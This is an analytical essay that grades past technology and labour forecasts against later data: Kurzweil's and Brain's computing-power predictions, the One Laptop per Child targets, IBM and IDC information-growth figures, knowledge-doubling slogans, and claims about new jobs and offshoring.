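| Operations per second | Whose figure | Supercomputer by 2013 | $1,000 computer by 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | true, but already so in 2005 | true |
| 10¹⁵ | Brain; Carlsmith's best guess | true (2008) | false |
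| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | true (2011) | false |
| 10¹⁷ | top of Carlsmith's main range | true but late (2018) | false |
| 10¹⁸ | Meuer | true but late (2022) | false |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, for a detailed simulation | false | false |

The supercomputer claim still holds if Kurzweil's figure is ten times too high or too low, but only if we allow a delay of five years. The $1,000 claim holds only if we use Moravec's figure, which is a hundred times lower than Kurzweil's.

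The results differ partly because a government that wants a faster supercomputer can buy more chips and electricity, as China did with Tianhe-2, while the buyer of a $1,000 computer gets only what falling prices allow. This makes the 2023 claim a much purer test of the trend.

### Marshall Brain's games machine

Brain's 2003 forecast tests the trend even better because it gives a price and three quantities. He wrote that by 2020 every child would play video games on a $500 machine with a processor running at about 10 trillion operations per second, a terabyte of working memory (RAM), and one or two petabytes of storage. At the time, only two or three machines in the world had that kind of power, including Japan's Earth Simulator, which had about 5,000 processors.

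Sony and Microsoft released new games consoles in November 2020, and the better version of each cost $499.

| | Around 2002 | Brain's forecast for 2020 | PlayStation 5 | Xbox Series X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second | about 2 billion | 10 trillion | 10.3 trillion | 12.2 trillion |
| Memory | 128 megabytes | 1 terabyte | 16 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Storage | 250 gigabytes | 1 to 2 petabytes | 825 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |

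The speed claim is **true**, and very close for a forecast made 17 years ahead. This grade is based on 32-bit operations, a fair measure because Brain described the processors of his day in terms of 32-bit multiplications. The memory claim is **false** by a factor of about 60, and the storage claim is **false** by a factor of at least 1,000. The claim that every child would have such a machine is also **false**, since Sony had sold only 4.5 million PlayStation 5s by the end of 2020.

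Brain looked back 20 years, saw improvements of 1,000 to 10,000 times or more, and assumed that the next 20 years would bring the same. The three results differ because each depended on a different industry.

Brain was counting on faster clocks as well as more transistors. Clock speeds had risen more than 300-fold in 20 years, and another 300-fold rise from the Pentium 4's 1.5 billion cycles per second would have given 450 billion by 2020. But the main processor in the PlayStation 5 runs at up to 3.5 billion cycles per second, a little slower than the fastest Pentium 4 of 2004.

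Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. For decades, engineers lowered a chip's voltage whenever they made its transistors smaller. Each transistor then used less power, so a chip could hold more of them and switch them faster without running hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, broke down in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so designers could no longer cut the voltage much, and faster clocks would have overheated the chip.

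The consoles reached 10 trillion operations per second with their graphics processors, whereas Brain was extrapolating from main processors. The PlayStation 5's graphics processor has 2,304 small arithmetic units, each of which can do a multiplication and an addition in one cycle, at up to 2.23 billion cycles per second, which gives 10.3 trillion operations per second. Games can use so many units at once because the colour of one pixel rarely depends on the colour of the next. The console's main processor manages only about a tenth as much. So Brain got the right total partly for the wrong reason, and he needed some luck. Consoles also improved more slowly than his method implies. The graphics chip in the Xbox 360 of 2005 did 240 billion operations per second, so speed grew about 43-fold in 15 years, doubling roughly every 2.8 years.

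Part of Brain's error on memory was avoidable. By his own figures, the RAM in a home computer had grown 2,000-fold in 20 years, from 64 kilobytes to 128 megabytes. Another 2,000-fold increase would have given 256 gigabytes. He got a terabyte by applying roughly the 10,000-fold growth of processors to memory as well, which accounts for about a factor of four in the error. The remaining factor of 16 came from a real slowdown in memory growth. A memory chip stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and manufacturers found capacitors harder to shrink than transistors. In 2020 a terabyte of RAM would have cost several times as much as the whole console.

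Brain's forecast of a petabyte of storage was more cautious than his data. Hard drive capacity had grown 25,000-fold in 20 years while prices fell by two thirds, and repeating that growth would have given more than six petabytes. But drives improved much more slowly after 2003. The $350 that bought 250 gigabytes in his day bought roughly 16 terabytes in 2020, about a sixtieth of his forecast. Consoles fell further short because their makers replaced hard drives with flash memory, which costs more per byte but loads games much faster. Players could also download a game again after deleting it, so few would have paid for a petabyte.

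A buyer in 2020 could therefore have had more storage or memory by giving up something else. Brain treated all three quantities as if they followed one law, but Moore's law did not apply to magnetic disks or to what people would want to buy.

### Why Kurzweil's curve ran ahead of the market

Clock speeds stopped rising, which also explains much of why the forecast for 2023 failed. In 2001 Kurzweil reasoned that every 24 months a chip would get twice as many transistors and its circuits would run twice as fast, so its computing power would quadruple, which is equivalent to doubling every year. Without the faster circuits, power doubles only every two years.

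He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought that three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes or optical computing would take over. None of these had replaced ordinary silicon in home computers by 2023. His curve passed 10¹⁴ around the end of 2016, about six years before a $1,000 graphics card did. The gap will widen as long as the real doubling time stays longer than the curve's.

Luu, who followed the chip industry's plans at the time, thinks Kurzweil could have foreseen the slowdown. Engineers widely expected Dennard scaling to end, and lecturers discussed it in undergraduate classes. Engineers also regarded the unusually rapid progress of those years as temporary, because companies were racing to beat a shared industry schedule. In Luu's view, Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what produced it. The same criticism applies to Brain, who wrote in 2003 that nothing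 indicated a slowdown any time soon. Brain's forecast held up better because it assumed slower growth and because graphics chips made up the shortfall.

### The whole human race for $1,000

The claim for 2049 is **not yet due**. It requires $1,000 of computing to reach 10²⁶ operations per second, which Kurzweil calculated by multiplying 10¹⁶ per person by 10 billion people. A $1,000 graphics card in 2023 could do about 10¹⁴. The missing factor of 10¹² is 40 doublings, so computing power per dollar would have to double about every eight months for 26 years.

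Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing hardware, estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 900 times as much computing power in 2049 as in 2023, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. By Kurzweil's measure, that equals about nine human brains, compared with the ten billion he forecast. Buying 10²⁶ operations per second in 2049 would cost around a trillion dollars, and the price would not fall to $1,000 until the 2120s.

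Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by relatively few years. How many years depends on the growth rate. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. At 30% annual growth, the same error moves it by almost nine years, and the hundredfold spread between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ makes the date uncertain by more than 17 years.

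A reader of the game designer Raph Koster's post *Shift happens* defended the video in a similar way, writing that even if all its predictions are off by a factor of 100, the processing power of the human species will cost $100,000 in 2049, which is still ridiculously cheap. But an error in an exponential trend grows over time. Kurzweil's curve was already about 80 times too high in 2023, and at the measured rate it will be a billion times too high by 2049.

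Shorter numbers can't close such a gap. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed each time, but only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Power is also a problem. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that did 10²⁶ operations per second and erased just one bit in each would draw at least 290 kilowatts, as much as a couple of hundred American homes. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less, but for the claim to hold, they would have to be on sale for $1,000.

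Brain's next forecast, that a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2040, looks much safer. If performance grew 30% a year from the 2023 level, it would reach that speed in the early 2030s.

### The $100 laptop

The last claim is about adoption. According to Postkiwi's transcription of the slide, a project to build a $100 laptop "is expecting to ship" 50 to 100 million of them a year to children in underdeveloped countries. Viewers surely took this as a forecast of shipments, so it should be graded as one, although the slide literally describes only an expectation, which the project did have.

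The project was One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded to sell simple, rugged computers to governments. The slide gives no year, but Carfi (2006), in *Nicholas Negroponte on One Laptop per Child*, noted that Negroponte set targets in a talk of 5 to 10 million laptops in 2007 and 50 to 100 million in 2008. That makes the end of 2008 a fair deadline. The preceding slide should have made viewers suspicious, since it put worldwide laptop shipments for the previous year at 47 million, and a new charity was proposing to match or double that within about two years.

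Negroponte aimed for such a large number because the low price depended on it. When a screen manufacturer turned him away, he answered that this was too bad, because he needed 100 million units a year, according to InternetNews' *Negroponte's $100 Notebook*. Large orders would persuade suppliers to design cheap parts, and the cheap parts would then bring in large orders. The plan failed because orders were too small to bring the price down, and the higher price discouraged further orders.

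*Thousands of $100 laptops to within a month* (2007), a February news report kept on the OLPC Wiki, put the price at $150. The project still hoped to make 50 million machines in 2008 and to reach 150 million children by 2010. ABC News' *One Laptop Per Child Sends PCs to Production* reported that the price was $176 when mass production began later in 2007, and that the project expected to have 3 million laptops available that October. According to Denton's *PC Moments 098*, the economic downturn then cut the project's funding and the price stayed at $199. Fewer than 100,000 people took part in a 2008 scheme in which buyers in rich countries paid for two laptops and gave one away. The project made further deals with governments up to 2011, and by the time Denton wrote it had distributed some 1.8 million laptops in total. That is around half a million a year, or one hundredth of the low end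 of the forecast, so the claim is **false**.

The laptop worked, and children in Peru, Uruguay and Rwanda used it. However, a commenter on OLPC News' *4P Computing* listed several features that never arrived as promised, including the $100 price and human-generated power. Asus and other companies also sold small, cheap laptops, to customers who could choose for themselves. Moore's law could make the parts cheaper, but Negroponte still had to persuade education ministries to spend $199 per child on a machine of unproven educational value.

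## Grading the claims about the growth of information

In July 2006, IBM forecast that the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours by 2010. In March 2007, Gantz and colleagues at IDC forecast that people's yearly output of digital information, including copies, would grow from 161 exabytes in 2006 to 988 exabytes in 2010. Both are trend claims, IBM's about the total stock of information and IDC's about the yearly output. Under steady exponential growth, a stock and its yearly additions double at the same pace, so we can compare the two forecasts directly.

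### What a doubling time implies

IBM's claim that the world's information would double every 11 hours is **false**, and arithmetic is enough to show this without data from 2010. A year has 8,760 hours, so doubling every 11 hours means 796 doublings a year, which would multiply the world's information by 2⁷⁹⁶, or about 10²⁴⁰. Even a single week at that pace would multiply it by about 40,000. In each 11-hour period, people would have had to record as much as they had accumulated in all of history up to that point.

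Without a source, we can't tell whether "hours" was a slip for a longer unit. If it was, the claim would be less absurd but still wrong. Doubling every 11 months would mean growth of 113% a year, about twice the rate IDC forecast.

"Did You Know?" contains a milder version. According to Postkiwi's transcription, the amount of new technical information "is doubling every 2 years", and "it's predicted to double every 72 hours by 2010". This prediction is also **false**. Doubling every 72 hours means about 122 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁶. The doubling time would also have had to shrink by a factor of more than 240 in four years, and the slides include no explanation for this.

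IDC's forecast gives total growth, which can be converted to a doubling time. Growth from 161 to 988 exabytes in four years is a factor of 6.1. The fourth root of 6.1 is 1.57, so the yearly growth rate is 57%. The doubling time in years is log 2 / log 1.57, which is 1.54, or about 18 months. Cheap cameras and broadband could plausibly produce growth this fast.

### IDC as forecaster and measurer

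IDC repeated its count for EMC, and the next edition put the 2007 total at 281 exabytes, above IDC's earlier forecast of 255, according to ITPro's *The 'digital universe' shows explosive growth*. EMC's *World Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years Driving Big Data Opportunity* (2011) reported in June that the total was more than doubling every two years and would reach 1.8 zettabytes that year. That implies roughly 1.2 zettabytes for 2010, so the forecast of 988 exabytes was a little under a fifth too low. The sixfold growth that IDC predicted did happen, so by IDC's count the claim is **true**.

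IDC supplied both the forecast and the outcome, and both rest on its assumptions about devices and copying. If people made half as many copies as IDC assumed, its figure of 161 exabytes for 2006 would be too high, but so would its later count for 2010, and the forecast would still look accurate. Outsiders can't redo the calculations because IDC published only broad categories, partly to protect clients who had paid for the underlying research.

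The best independent check is a February 2011 paper by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. The mailing-list thread *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight* quotes their description of the method. For 60 technologies, 21 analog and 39 digital, they multiplied the number of installed devices by the performance of each, for every year from 1986 to 2007. They used 1,120 sources and explained their assumptions in a supplement.

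The Technium's *The Amount of Information in the World* (2011) reports that the world's capacity to store information grew 23% a year, its telecommunications capacity 28% and its computing capacity 58%. At those rates, the three capacities multiply by 2.3, 2.7 and 6.2 over four years. Only computing grew about as fast as IDC forecast that information would, so a grader who judged the claim by storage or telecommunications would have marked it wrong.

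This doesn't refute IDC, because Hilbert and López measured what the world could store and transmit, whereas IDC counted everything people created, stored or not. Hilbert and López's period also ended in 2007, and their totals included analog media that digital ones were replacing, so digital storage grew faster than 23%. But their figures do narrow the meaning of the grade to this: IDC correctly predicted the growth of a quantity it had defined itself. No outside measurement confirms the size of that quantity.

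Two of IDC's later forecasts of worldwide data, both for 2025, have also come due. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Worldwide Data Will Surge to 163 Zettabytes by 2025* (2017) reported the first, of 163 zettabytes. The second was 175 zettabytes, up from 33 in 2018. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* described this as growth of 61% a year, but the two totals imply only 27%.

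IDC's latest estimate is that 6.9 petabytes of data were generated per second in 2025, or about 218 zettabytes for the year. IDC's chief executive presented the figure in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026). By this measure, the earlier forecasts were 25% and 20% too low. The estimate comes from a study published in May 2025 (IDC, 2025), so it was partly a forecast too.

All three forecasts were too low, even though IDC's sponsors sell storage and might be expected to favor high estimates. IDC may be cautious, or it may have widened its count over time. The 2007 paper covered information "created, captured, and replicated", and the 2025 study adds "consumed". It is hard to tell why the forecasts were low because IDC produced both the forecasts and the later figures used to grade them.

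Growth has slowed a great deal since IDC's first forecast, which did well partly because it covered only four years. At 57% a year, 988 exabytes in 2010 would have become about 860 zettabytes by 2025, four times IDC's estimate. Larini expects 17.1 petabytes per second in 2029, which implies growth of 25% a year, or a doubling about every three years.

### Users, photographs and storage

Some of the 2007 paper's smaller claims can also be checked against independent counts. Gantz and colleagues put the number of internet users at 1.1 billion in 2006 and expected another 500 million by 2010. About two billion people were online by the end of 2010, so the claim is **true**, though the increase was closer to 900 million.

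IDC also forecast that people would take more than 500 billion digital pictures in 2010, up from about 250 billion in 2006. This claim **cannot be scored** because most photographs never leave the device that took them, and market researchers estimate the total from camera ownership and surveys, much as IDC did. Comparing the forecast with another such estimate would show only whether the two models gave similar results.

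IDC predicted that in 2007 the information created (255 exabytes) would exceed the storage available for it (246 exabytes) for the first time, and that the gap would then widen because storage would grow only 35% a year. The prediction is **true** by IDC's count, as a comparison of two totals. EMC was still reporting in 2011 that data was growing faster than storage.

Many readers would have taken IDC's headline comparison to mean that the world was about to run out of room, which is **false**. People don't want to keep most of what IDC counts, such as a television signal after they have watched the program. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* reports that people created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and kept less than 2% of it into 2021. Gantz and colleagues acknowledged that not all the bits would need storing and wrote that the economics of storage "seem to work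 out over time", but the headline comparison was much more useful to a company selling disks.

### The other information slides in "Did You Know?"

According to one slide, the world will generate an estimated 1.5 exabytes of unique new information "this year", more than in the previous 5,000 years. The number probably comes from researchers at UC Berkeley, who estimated that the world produced between 1 and 2 exabytes of unique information a year. In a follow-up, UC Berkeley (2003) explained that this estimate was for 1999, and put new information on paper, film, magnetic and optical media at about 5 exabytes for 2002, a figure quoted in Oakland University's handout *The Information Explosion*. The claim is **false**, because the previous 5,000 years include 2002, and that year's total alone was more than 1.5 exabytes.

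In this case the slide's number was too low. About 40 exabytes of IDC's total for 2006 was original information, 27 times Fisch's figure. The number had become 40 exabytes when Euromoney reprinted the slide's text, so someone had probably updated it from IDC's paper.

The update kept the comparison with the previous 5,000 years, but the comparison is also wrong with the new number. If output grows at a steady yearly rate g, all earlier output adds up to the current year's output divided by g. At 57% a year, that is 1.75 times the current year's output. A single year can match all previous years combined only if output doubles every year.

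Another slide compares a week of *The New York Times* with the information a person was likely to come across in a lifetime in the 18th century. Oakland University's handout has an older version, from *Newsweek* in 1998, that compares a single weekday edition with a lifetime in the 17th century. The slide's claim **cannot be scored**, because nobody knows how much information an 18th-century farmer came across, or whether everyday knowledge about the weather and neighbors should count.

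The forecast on the most extreme of these slides is that the capacity of optical fiber will triple every six months for at least the next 20 years, starting from laboratory tests that sent 10 trillion bits per second down one strand. That would be forty triplings, or growth by a factor of about 10¹⁹. In 2023 researchers in Japan sent 22.9 quadrillion bits per second down an experimental fiber with 38 cores. This is a remarkable improvement, about 2,300 times the figure on the slide, but it amounts to seven triplings in 17 years. At the forecast rate, seven triplings would have taken three and a half years, so the claim is **false**.

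### Is technical information doubling every two years?

Besides its forecast for 2010, the slide about technical information made a claim about the present. Nobody has measured "technical information" as such. The nearest thing with a long record is the scientific literature, whose growth Bornmann and Mutz (2014) measured in *Growth rates of modern science*. They counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a large database of journals, and found that yearly output grew by 3% a year, doubling in about 24 years. They also sorted the 756 million references in those publications by the year of the work cited. The number of references to each year's work grew by 8% a year from the 1920s to about 2000, doubling in about nine years.

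The true rate probably lies between the two. The Web of Science covers only part of the literature, so counting its contents can miss growth elsewhere. Counting references exaggerates growth because scientists cite old papers less often, which makes the early literature look smaller than it was. Milojević, writing for the OECD, reports doubling times of 9 to 15 years from several studies. In the physical and technical sciences, the fields closest to the slide's subject, the accumulated number of publications has doubled roughly every 12 years since the Second World War.

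| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical information, in "Did You Know?" | 41% | 2 years |
| Digital information, IDC's forecast for 2006–2010 | 57% | 18 months |
| Computing capacity, Hilbert and López | 58% | 18 months |
| Telecommunications capacity, Hilbert and López | 28% | 34 months |
| Storage capacity, Hilbert and López | 23% | 40 months |
| Cited references, Bornmann and Mutz | 8% | 9 years |
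| Publications in the Web of Science, Bornmann and Mutz | 3% | 24 years |

The claim is **false**, because even by the fastest measure the literature grows at less than a quarter of the slide's rate. A doubling time of two years would be about right for digital data, and someone may have applied that figure to technical information.

The next slide concludes that half of what students learn in the first year of a four-year technical degree "will be outdated by their third year of study". This wouldn't follow even if technical information did double every two years. When a library doubles its collection, half its books are new, but the old ones are still there and most are still right. Learning Guild's *Marc My Words*, a column for corporate trainers, warns about the growth of knowledge but acknowledges that new discoveries more often add to older ideas than replace them.

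To grade the conclusion, we need a rate at which technical knowledge goes out of date, and good measurements are scarce. Oakland University's handout quotes a 1991 book by Marvin Cetron and Owen Davies that gives an engineer's professional information a half-life of five years. The quotation includes no method, but we can use it as an upper limit on the rate because Cetron and Davies were trying to impress readers with how perishable knowledge is. At that rate, 24% of what a student learns is out of date after two years, about half the slide's figure. First-year students also mostly learn calculus, mechanics and basic chemistry, which change far more slowly than professional practice. The claim is **false**, although it may hold for a course on one software package.

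Citations offer some evidence of faster turnover. Bornmann and Mutz quote an earlier finding that references in the natural sciences and medicine peak at papers about three years old. But citations measure what researchers are paying attention to, and researchers may stop citing a paper either because it was wrong or because its result is now in textbooks.

### From data to "knowledge"

These slogans conflate data, publications and knowledge. If someone sends a phone video to ten friends, the world has more data but no new publications. Larini says that only a tenth of the data generated is original content, compared with IDC's estimate of a quarter for 2006. By those shares, original data grew about 540-fold between 2006 and 2025, while the total grew about 1,350-fold.

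Publication counts are a poor measure of knowledge too, because scientists can split one result into several papers and databases add journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study in which the number of articles in the Web of Science rose 34% between 2000 and 2008, but only 17% with the effect of wider coverage removed. They also say it is unclear whether more publications mean more "actionable knowledge". Milojević treats the growth of papers and the growth of knowledge as separate questions, and looks at the "cognitive extent" of research, roughly the range of ideas it covers.

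Knowledge has no agreed unit, so people have been able to claim almost any doubling time for it. In 1996 and 1997 alone, magazines, newspapers and conference speakers gave figures ranging from two to thirty years. In another book, published in 1989, Cetron and Davies predicted that knowledge would double four times before that year's kindergartners left high school, or about once every three years.

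IBM's figure joined this tradition after its deadline had passed. A November 2011 blog post, *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours* (Dikian, 2011), still cited the white paper and quoted its phrase "information base", but the post's title changed the subject from information to knowledge. The most influential version was Industry Tap's short article *Knowledge Doubling Curve*, published in April 2013. It changed the 11 hours to 12, dropped the deadline, and gave the "internet of things" as the cause, all "according to IBM".

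The article also added IBM's figure to the end of a curve credited to the inventor Buckminster Fuller, on which knowledge doubled every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. The result looked like a long historical trend that was speeding up. The futurist Leonhard reposted the text as "pretty amazing stats" in *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*, and the business book *Rookie Smarts* lists the article in its first endnote.

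Later writers gave new dates. Learning Guild's column attributes to IBM a prediction that knowledge would double every 11 to 12 hours by 2020. It says the precision of this prediction is "Hard to tell" but calls the trend incontrovertible. Feras Batarseh, a data scientist, wrote on the LSE Business Review blog that knowledge was "almost doubling every day", though he acknowledged that this was hard to measure or validate.

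Petar Knezevich, a reader of that post, did the arithmetic that most of these writers had skipped. He started from 10²¹ bytes on the internet and an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the known universe. The second number is 10⁵⁹ times the first, so reaching it takes 196 doublings. At one doubling every 12 hours, the internet would take less than 100 days to hold more bytes than the known universe has particles.

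A grader can mark IBM's original claim about "information" false because people can estimate the number of bytes in the world. Later versions changed "information" to "knowledge", which nobody can count, so strictly they cannot be scored. They have also lost their connection to IBM, and by December 2022 the futurist Carroll (2022) was crediting the 12-hour figure to Ray Kurzweil in *23 Trends for 2023*.

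The figure now appears in writing about artificial intelligence. Carroll's *It's not what you know* cites estimates that knowledge was approaching a doubling every 12 hours between 2020 and 2025, and names AI as a main driver of the acceleration. It also says the world creates 2.5 quintillion bytes of data a day, which is about 0.9 zettabytes a year. That total is slightly below IDC's forecast for 2010 and about 1/240 of IDC's estimate for 2025.

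## Grading the claims about new jobs and jobs moved abroad

One of the most repeated slides about work in "Did You Know?" credits Richard Riley, President Clinton's education secretary, with the claim that the top ten in-demand jobs of 2010 did not exist in 2004. Doxtdator (2017), in *A Field Guide to "Jobs that Don't Exist Yet"*, traced the claim through Fisch's notes to Ian Jukes, one of the education speakers whose material Fisch used. Jukes told Doxtdator by email that he had heard Riley give the opening speech at a conference in Columbia, South Carolina, on or about 7 August 2006, and had written the line down as closely as he could. Fisch posted his slides about a week later, on 15 August. Nobody has found Riley's source for the claim, and by March 2007 Fisch himself was uncomfortable with the quotation.

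The general idea is much older. Clinton told young people in Birmingham in 1996 that in a few years they would be doing jobs nobody had invented yet. Doxtdator's earliest example is from October 1957, when Devereux Josephs, chairman of the New York Life Insurance Company, told a conference on high schools, "Our young people will fill many jobs that do not now exist." Josephs was defending schools and expected the gains from new ideas to be widely shared. Fisch's version sounds more like a warning because it appears between slides on the rise of China and India and the decline of the British Empire. It also has two dates and a number, so we can grade it.

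### The top ten jobs of 2010

"In demand" could mean the occupations with the most workers, the most vacancies or the fastest growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes lists of all three. The next table gives the top ten for vacancies and for growth from its *Employment Projections* (2012), which cover 2010 to 2020.

| Most job openings, 2010–20 | Fastest growth, 2010–20 |
| --- | --- |
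| Retail salespersons | Personal care aides |
| Cashiers | Home health aides |
| Waiters and waitresses | Biomedical engineers |
| Registered nurses | Helpers of bricklayers and tile setters |
| Fast-food and similar workers | Helpers of carpenters |
| Office clerks | Veterinary technicians |
| Laborers and freight movers | Reinforcing iron and rebar workers |
| Customer service representatives | Physical therapist assistants |
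| Home health aides | Helpers of plumbers and pipelayers |
| Janitors | Event planners |

All of these jobs existed in 2004. The ten largest occupations in May 2010, listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment Statistics (OES) Highlights* (2011), also existed then. Nine of them are in the left-hand column, and the tenth is secretaries, in place of home health aides. The claim is **false** by every measure.

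A defender could fairly reply that official categories change slowly and hide small new occupations. Somebody who wrote iPhone apps in 2010 had a job that nobody had in 2004, but the Bureau counted that person as a software developer. To reach the top ten for openings, though, a hidden occupation would have needed more vacancies than janitors, who were tenth with 682,000 over the decade. The ten largest occupations also held more than a fifth of all US jobs, so if all ten had been new, at least one worker in five would have moved into a new occupation within six years.

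One reading makes the claim true, but only trivially. If jobs are ranked by percentage growth since 2004, any job that did not exist then comes first because it has grown from zero, however few people do it. Percentages can also mislead about jobs that already existed. In *Occupational employment projections to 2014*, the Bureau's forecast from the year before Riley's speech, Hecker (2005) expected the number of biomedical engineers to grow almost twice as fast as the number of industrial engineers, but industrial engineers to gain about nine times as many jobs.

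The slide also says that schools are preparing students for jobs that don't exist yet, using technologies nobody has invented, to solve problems nobody has recognized. This claim **cannot be scored** because it doesn't specify a date or what share of students it applies to, so a single student in a new job would make it true.

### How ten jobs became 65% of children

Later versions of the claim dropped the dates and added a percentage. The World Economic Forum's 2016 *Future of Jobs* report said that "by one popular estimate" 65% of children entering primary school would end up in types of job that did not exist yet. It cited "Shift Happens", which contains no such figure. *Anxiety-based education policy* (Drayton, 2018) describes how the writer Derek Newton traced the number from a 2018 IBM report to an article in *Fortune*, then to the Forum, and finally to Fisch and McLeod. McLeod told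 Newton that they had never used the statistic and that he wasn't sure where it came from.

Cathy Davidson, a professor who writes about education, did more than anyone to popularize the figure with her 2011 book *Now You See It*. In *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?*, she recalls first reading it in a 2007 book by Jim Carroll, the futurist who later credited Kurzweil with the 12-hour doubling of knowledge. She followed his citation to an Australian website, which listed categories of new jobs such as genetic counseling. When readers kept quoting the number, she tried and failed to contact the people behind the study. The site was gone, and a new government had closed the council that ran it. Doxtdator (2018), in *How 'Jobs That Don't Exist Yet' Shape Educational 'Reinvention'*, adds that the footnote in her book cites a US Department of Labor study that doesn't contain the figure.

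Davidson stopped using the claim in about 2012, partly because its source had disappeared and partly because she had begun to doubt what "job" meant. BBC researchers who compared present and past job titles for a radio program found that, on the most generous count, perhaps a third of today's jobs were new. Davidson thinks titles don't show how the work itself has changed. A New York taxi driver who now drives for Uber still drives a car for hire, but without set hours or benefits, and in her view close to 100% of jobs have changed in some such way. She may well be right, but a forecaster could have said the same in 1960 or 1990, and it doesn't help a school decide what to teach.

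The 65% claim is **not yet due**, since children who started school in 2016 will be working into the 2070s. We can still assess whether it is plausible, because economists have measured how quickly new kinds of work appear.

### The best evidence for the idea

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues linked a database of new job titles covering eight decades to US census records to study where new work comes from and whether it makes up for the work that automation removes. They found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. VoxEU's *The Geography and Determinants of 'New Work' in the United States* (2024) gives the share as 63%, and mentions another study in which the most advertised jobs of 1990 had not existed as titles in the 1950s. So Josephs was right that young people would fill many new jobs.

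A job title is narrower than an occupation. A hospital that creates a new title for a specialized nurse adds to the count of new titles, but nursing is still an old occupation. People who repeat the result sometimes swap the two terms, as the investment firm Apollo did in the heading of its chart *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024).

The result also took 78 years to build up. If a constant fraction of workers moved from old titles to new ones each year, and 40% still had old titles after 78 years, the share with old titles after t years would be 0.4^(t/78). After six years that share would be 93%, leaving about 7% of workers in new titles. If new titles had gained the same number of percentage points every year, the figure would be just under 5%. The real pace varied from decade to decade, but it would have to be several times faster for Riley's claim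 to be true. Those 5 to 7% of workers are also spread over many new titles, so none is likely to be among the country's ten largest.

The same formula gives a rough check on the 65% figure. When the children who started school in 2016 are about 40, a third of workers would have job titles that were new since 2016. When they reach 67, about half would, and the share would not reach 65% until around 2105. The figure is not absurd, because young people may be more likely than their elders to take new kinds of jobs, and "ultimately" could mean at any time in a career. But it is higher than the historical pace supports, and nobody who repeated it offered a reason to expect a faster pace.

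The kinds of new jobs have also changed. According to SciTechDaily, many of those created in the first half of the period were middle-class jobs in factories and offices, while more recent ones have tended to be either well-paid professional jobs or low-paid service jobs. The slides were meant to make teachers think about advanced technology, and nothing in them points to the low-paid service jobs.

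### Ten to fourteen jobs by age 38

Another slide gives an estimate, attributed to the US Department of Labor, of how many jobs "today's learner" will have by age 38. The number is 10 to 14 in the version on the website MarketingProfs, but 10 to 16 in the version Kenney copied into *MBA 101*, a blog post for the magazine *IndustryWeek*.

Unlike Riley's claim, this one is partly based on a real survey. The Department's statisticians have interviewed the same group of nearly 10,000 Americans since 1979. People born in the later years of the baby boom, from 1957 to 1964, had held an average of 10 jobs between the ages of 18 and 38, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number of Jobs Held, Labor Market Activity, and Earnings Growth* (2004). The Bureau's *Younger boomers* (2004) gives a more exact figure of 10.2. So someone had turned a measurement of people already around 40 into the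 low end of the slide's forecast about schoolchildren. Nothing in these releases accounts for the 14 or the 16.

The survey's definition of a job also makes the number less surprising. The Bureau counts any uninterrupted period of work with one employer, so a summer in an ice-cream shop counts as a job. The boomers held more than two thirds of their jobs before they turned 28. Men averaged 4.5 jobs between 18 and 22, and 2.5 between 33 and 38.

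Strictly, the claim is **not yet due** for most of the pupils at Fisch's school. Those who were 18 in 2006 turned 38 in 2026, and the youngest will do so around 2030. The closest group with a full record is Americans born from 1980 to 1984, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed in a second survey. They had held an average of 9.0 jobs by the end of age 36, according to the Bureau's *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health for those Born 1980-1984* (2024), and 9.4 by the end of age 38, as WorldatWork reported in May 2026. If we grade the claim on this group, it is **false**, though the group's average is less than one job below the low end of the range.

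Reading the slide as evidence that careers were becoming less stable was a bigger mistake, because the average number of jobs fell slightly between the two generations. The high end of the range was never realistic, since the late boomers had averaged only 12.3 jobs by age 52, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number of Jobs, Labor Market Experience, and Earnings Growth* (2019).

### Service jobs moved abroad

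In the same years, many Americans worried that cheap communications would let companies move office work to countries such as India. Forrester, a technology research firm, forecast in 2002 that 3.3 million US service jobs would go abroad by 2015. The forecast **cannot be scored**, because no agency counts the jobs that companies move. If a bank opens a call center in Manila instead of hiring in Ohio, there is no layoff to record, yet Forrester might reasonably have counted those jobs.

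Forrester's forecast that 3.3 million jobs would move to other countries amounted to roughly 250,000 a year, in an economy with about 146 million jobs in 2004. Service employment rose from 108 million in 2000 to about 121 million in 2014, despite a deep recession. The forecast could still be correct if employers created many more jobs at home, but even then the losses did not shrink the service sector.

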